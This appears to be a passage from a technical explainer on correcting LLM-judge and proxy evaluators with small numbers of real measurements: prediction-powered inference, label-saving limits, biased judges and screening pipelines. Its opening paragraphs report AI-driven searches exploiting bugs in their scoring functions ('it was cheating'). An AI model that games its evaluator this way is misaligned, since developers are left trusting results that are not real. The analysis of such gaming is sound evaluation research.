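The mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* mostly dealt with exploits by watching for them. One participant recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The mathematicians typically ran a short experiment, looked at the results, changed the scoring and started again. They moved on to runs of several days only after a few rounds of this.

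The interface included an LLM that checked each new experiment for exploits the AlphaEvolve team had seen before. Participants found it helpful, but new exploits still often appeared during the search. The study didn't compare experiments with and without this check, and by its own account there is limited evidence that such tools work. Participants also had no strict compute limits, so they could restart more easily than most users could.

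Each new constraint blocks only the exploits it covers. Suppose an evaluator has ten separate bugs, and each candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering any particular one. In a search of 1,000 random candidates, the chance that at least one candidate triggers a bug is 63%. Fixing one bug lowers this to 59%, and fixing nine lowers it to 10%. But if the developer then extends the search to 10,000 candidates, the chance rises back to 63%, even with only one bug left.

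Someone also has to recognise the exploit. The mathematicians relied heavily on pictures of the objects their programs had built, which were much easier to check than code that could run to more than 1,000 lines. An expert can often see that a geometric arrangement breaks the rules. But a battery engineer looking at a charging schedule may not be able to tell that the evaluator omits a form of wear, and might learn of it only by testing a physical cell.

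## Correcting a model-built evaluator with a few real measurements

A developer with 100 expert labels or a dozen battery tests can use them to correct an evaluator's scores. The right correction depends on the goal. Knowing the evaluator's average error is enough to estimate how good a system is on average, but it doesn't help find the best of many candidates, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

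### Estimating an average

In an invented example, an LLM judge passes 72% of 5,000 answers from a chatbot. Experts and the judge then each grade the same 100 other answers, picked at random.

| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| Judge fails | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The experts' pass rate of 62% is unbiased, but with only 100 answers its standard error is 4.9 percentage points. The judge's 72% has a standard error of only 0.6 points, but the judge is too lenient. Prediction-powered inference, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare with older methods, combines the two. It takes the judge's average on the $N$ unlabelled answers and subtracts the judge's average error on the $n$ labelled ones:

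$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(\hat y_j - y_j).$$

Here $\hat y$ is the judge's verdict and $y$ the experts', with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The judge passed 8 more of the 100 labelled answers than the experts did, so the corrected estimate is 72% − 8% = 64%.

The two sets of answers are independent, so their variances add. The judge and the experts disagreed on 16% of the labelled answers, and the average error was 0.08, which gives

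$$\frac{0.72 \times 0.28}{5{,}000} + \frac{0.16 - 0.08^2}{100} \approx 0.00004 + 0.00154.$$

The square root is 0.040, so the standard error is 4.0 points. Without the judge, experts would have to label about 150 answers to get the same precision, so the judge saves about 50 labels. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 labelled answers, so having the judge grade another 50,000 would barely reduce it.

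If the judge is poor, the correction can add more noise than it removes. A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge an adjustable weight $\lambda$. It starts from the experts' average and adds $\lambda$ times the result of subtracting the judge's average on the labelled answers from its average on the unlabelled ones. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 removes the judge from the estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. In the example the best weight is about 0.68, which gives an estimate of 63.4% and a standard error of 3.7 points. In practice the developer must estimate the weight from the same 100 labels, so the true error will be slightly larger.

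An older method, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, calculates the true pass rate from the judge's overall pass rate and its error rates. The judge passes 93.5% of good answers, 31.6% of bad ones and 72% overall, which gives an estimated true pass rate of 65.2%. The standard error is about 5.6 points, which is larger than if we ignored the judge and used only the real measurements. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this estimator in large samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses the judge's error rates, but in a constrained statistical model that can allow those rates to vary by type of output.

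### Why the labelled items must be random

All these estimates assume that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers the developer wants to evaluate. In the table, experts fail 12 of the 70 answers that the judge passed. If the experts had checked only those 70, the average error would appear to be 17 points, and the corrected pass rate would be 55% instead of 64%.

A search breaks this assumption because it measures candidates with high proxy scores. Those scores tend to be overestimates, so their average error is too large to apply to the other candidates. The candidates also change during the search, so an error measured in the first generation may be out of date by the fiftieth. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying this method to AI evaluation assumes that the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier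 results, and extends the method to rankings where it does.

Answers can have different chances of being labelled, as long as every answer has some chance and the developer knows what it is. If experts check a random 10% of the answers the judge failed and 2% of those it passed, the developer can correct for the difference by counting each error found among the passed answers five times as heavily as one found among the failed answers.

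*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) uses random audits of this kind, and its results stay valid whenever the developer decides to stop. The method was tested in simulations with bad judges. In one, the judges' errors had a correlation of about 0.82, and in another, the judges were misled in the same way on 8% of items. The estimates remained valid in both because validity depends on the random audits, though the developer needs more labels when the judge is worse.

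### Choosing a representative subset

Metric Match, a method by Unell and colleagues, picks a subset on which models agree with each other about as much as they do overall, instead of drawing a simple random sample. It estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with people's, which can help a developer decide whether to use the judge, but it doesn't estimate a system's average quality.

On average, the method needed 32.5% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same accuracy. In a medical example, it needed 25 labels instead of 50, which would save $1,042 if each label took five minutes and the expert charged $500 an hour.

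However, Metric Match beat random selection in only 53.8% of individual trials. Its average error was still much lower, probably because it avoids very unrepresentative subsets. The advantage was greatest with 5 or 10 labels, and with 50 it did better in only about half the trials. A developer who labels one subset can't tell whether it gives an accurate estimate, and the usual confidence interval formulas don't apply because the subset isn't a simple random sample.

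### The limit on how many labels a judge can save

In the chatbot example, 100 labels with the judge were as informative as about 150 without it, or at most 176 with the best weight. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

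The proof has two steps. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, each label is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels used alone, however many answers the judge grades. Then, if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the system succeeds, $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5, so the factor can't exceed 2.

The condition is more restrictive than it sounds. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right. A judge that passes every answer agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but it saves no labels because its verdict is always the same. A judge that rejects all ten wrong answers and ten right ones also agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but with its verdicts, 100 labels give as precise an estimate as 180 labels alone. The limit therefore covers judges that are right no more often than one that passes everything. A judge's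 agreement rate is also a poor guide to how many labels it will save.

The theorem assumes that true verdicts are pass or fail, that the labelled items are a random sample, and that the correction doesn't model how the judge's accuracy varies from item to item. The condition on accuracy is most natural when judging is about as hard as doing the task. When checking is much easier, as with a Sudoku, a judge can be far more accurate than the system and save more labelling.

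Dorner and colleagues extend the result to judges that give a probability instead of a firm verdict. The ceiling of 2 still holds for prediction-powered inference, though they don't prove it for every unbiased method. They also show that if the judge makes only a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the system, the ceiling rises to $2/\varepsilon$, so a judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes has a ceiling of 8. Real gains can be much smaller than the ceiling. In the chatbot example, the judge made 16 mistakes to the chatbot's 38, but using it still didn't double the value of the labels.

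Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversations. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain stayed below a factor of 2 except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Dividing the items into groups and correcting each group separately also rarely gained more than a factor of 2. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem doesn't depend on their ability, so better judges will save more only if they improve faster than the systems they judge.

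A more recent model also leaves people with a lot of labeling to do. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. If wins were split evenly between the chatbots and GPT-5.2 erred equally often in each direction, adding its predictions to 100 human labels would give an estimate only about as precise as 115 human labels alone. The paper tries to improve on this by training a classifier to identify comparisons where GPT-5.2 is likely to agree with people.

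### When the judge is biased against better candidates

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge's errors don't always cancel out when a developer compares systems, and can even reverse the ranking. Suppose a judge marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and every system being judged gets right everything the judge gets right. One system can then be better than another only by correctly answering more of the questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those correct answers wrong, so it ranks the systems in exactly the reverse order.

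Real cases are less extreme. Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate on MMLU, judged the ten best models on a public leaderboard for that test. Its ranking was badly distorted but not fully reversed. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes judges whose biases vary between the alternatives they compare, such as versions of a chatbot.

Correcting each system separately solves the problem but takes many labels. If two chatbots had corrected pass rates of 64% and 68%, and the judge made errors like those in the table, the developer would need about 960 labels per chatbot before the 4-point gap was twice its standard error.

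A developer can find the best system with fewer labels by no longer labeling outputs from systems that are clearly behind. Bandit algorithms do this by using the results so far to choose which system to evaluate next. *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits* (2026), from the same group, applies them where a judge scores every output and experts check only some. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) uses predicted scores to guide the choice. Biased predictions can lead to the wrong model, so its method, PULSE, corrects them with real results. PULSE finds the best model sooner when the predictions are informative, and can behave much like an ordinary bandit algorithm when they aren't.

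Removing a known bias, such as a preference for length, without new labels would take less work. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) finds that this helps when length is unrelated to quality but can do harm when the two are related. On a set of chatbot answers whose reference ranking also favoured detail, the method recovered 52% of the true top two after correcting for length, down from 58%. A developer needs some trusted labels to find out whether length is related to quality.

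### How many of the top candidates to measure

Scores for battery charging schedules are easier to correct because a battery's measured lifetime can replace the proxy score, as real results replace proxy scores in Janus.

The earlier example had 100 candidates and a proxy whose correlation with true quality was 0.7. In this version, a laboratory measures the candidates with the highest proxy scores and keeps the best of those. The table shows the winner's expected quality, in standard deviations above average.

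| Candidates measured | Expected quality of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 2.30 |
| 10 | 2.40 |
| All 100 | 2.51 |

Measuring the proxy's top five candidates recovers most of what would have been lost to its errors, and measuring the next five adds little. Measuring five candidates at random would give only 1.16. The calculation assumes normally distributed errors. If a bug in the proxy gave several bad candidates extremely high scores, they could take up all five measurements.

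### Chains of evaluators

A developer with thousands of candidates can run evaluators in sequence, where each stage is more faithful than the one before it but takes more resources. For example, an LLM judge might read every charging schedule, a fitted formula score the better half, a detailed simulation run on a few dozen, and the laboratory test the last five.

Even a short chain of evaluations can save work. Cheng and colleagues describe GEPA, a search tool that tries each new program on a small batch of test cases and runs the full evaluation only if results on that batch improve.

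The hard part is deciding how many candidates each stage should let through. Woo, Qian and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Decision Making in High-Throughput Virtual Screening Pipelines*, study this for molecules. Their method has two steps:

1. It uses a sample of molecules scored by every stage to estimate how the scores are jointly distributed.
2. It chooses thresholds $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_{N-1}$ that maximise the expected number of molecules passing every stage within a computing budget $C$. The threshold for the last stage is fixed in advance.

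If $y_i$ is a molecule's score at stage $i$, $c_i$ is the cost of scoring one molecule there, and $n_i$ is the number of molecules that reach that stage, the problem is

$$\max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_{N-1}} \Pr(y_1 \ge \lambda_1, \dots, y_N \ge \lambda_N) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,n_i \le C.$$

A second version has no fixed budget and weighs the number of molecules found against the total cost. Woo and colleagues tested it in a simulation with 100,000 molecules, 100 of which could pass the last stage. Scoring one molecule cost 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 units, depending on the stage. The table compares their thresholds with the common rule of sending a fixed share of molecules on to the next stage. Costs are relative to running the last stage on every molecule, and correlations are between neighbouring stages.

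| Rule | Found, correlation 0.8 | Cost | Found, correlation 0.5 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised thresholds | 99 | 14% | 96 | 50% |
| Pass on the top 75% | 100 | 49% | 93 | 49% |
| Pass on the top 50% | 98 | 16% | 69 | 16% |
| Pass on the top 25% | 78 | 2.5% | 28 | 2.5% |
| Pass on the top 10% | 26 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |

The last stage uses most of the units, 12.5 million of 15.6 million under the 50% rule, although only 12,500 molecules reach it. The early stages are worth running mainly because they keep molecules out of the last one. But each also permanently rejects some good molecules, so the rules that pass on few molecules miss many good ones.

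Optimised thresholds are only slightly better than the best fixed rule in each case. They are useful mainly because the best fixed share depends on how closely the stages agree. The 50% rule works well at a correlation of 0.8 but misses almost a third of the good molecules at 0.5, and a developer who hasn't estimated the correlation wouldn't know which result to expect.

Woo and colleagues wanted to find nearly all the good molecules, but a search may need only one. For a search that needs only one, the 10% rule is efficient at a correlation of 0.8, since it finds 26 good molecules for 0.4% of the cost.

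In this simulation, a molecule counts as good if it passes the last stage, so the results don't cover errors in the last stage itself. Only real measurements can reveal those errors, which can be large. Woo and colleagues also built a chain to identify a type of RNA, and their most accurate program for its last stage classified about 83% of molecules correctly.

### Measuring some candidates regardless of their score

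A laboratory that tests only the candidates that pass every stage never finds the good ones that a proxy underrated, and it also misjudges how accurate the proxy is. In the earlier example, the proxy's correlation was 0.7 overall but only 0.37 among its own top 10%. A laboratory that estimated the correlation from those candidates would set the thresholds badly.

Measuring a few randomly chosen candidates avoids this problem. Using the molecule simulation's figures, running the last stage on 100 random molecules would take 100,000 units, less than 1% of what the optimised chain uses at a correlation of 0.8. Those molecules would probably include no good ones, but they would show how the stages' scores are related across the whole population. A laboratory running four-day battery tests might manage only a few random measurements, and would learn less from them.

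Random choices also help show why a candidate does well. Suppose every charging schedule a laboratory has tested includes either both a rest halfway through and a slow finish, or neither. The results can't show which feature extends the battery's life, and more tests of the same kinds of schedule won't help. *ExpEvolve* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for program search. If two possible explanations of the scores agree on every program a search evaluates, under at least one of them the search will on average fall short of the best program by a fixed amount, however many programs it evaluates.

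Searches easily end up in this position because they concentrate on variations of their current best programs. ExpEvolve therefore reserves a minimum share of each generation for programs produced from randomly chosen examples. It beat two similar search tools in most settings on 11 mathematical tasks, but it also has other new features, so those results don't show how much the random share contributed.

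When choosing rejected candidates to test at random, a laboratory can favour those just below the threshold, where underrated ones are most likely to be, as long as every rejected candidate still has a known chance of being tested. With the weights described earlier, the same tests can then also correct an estimate of average quality.
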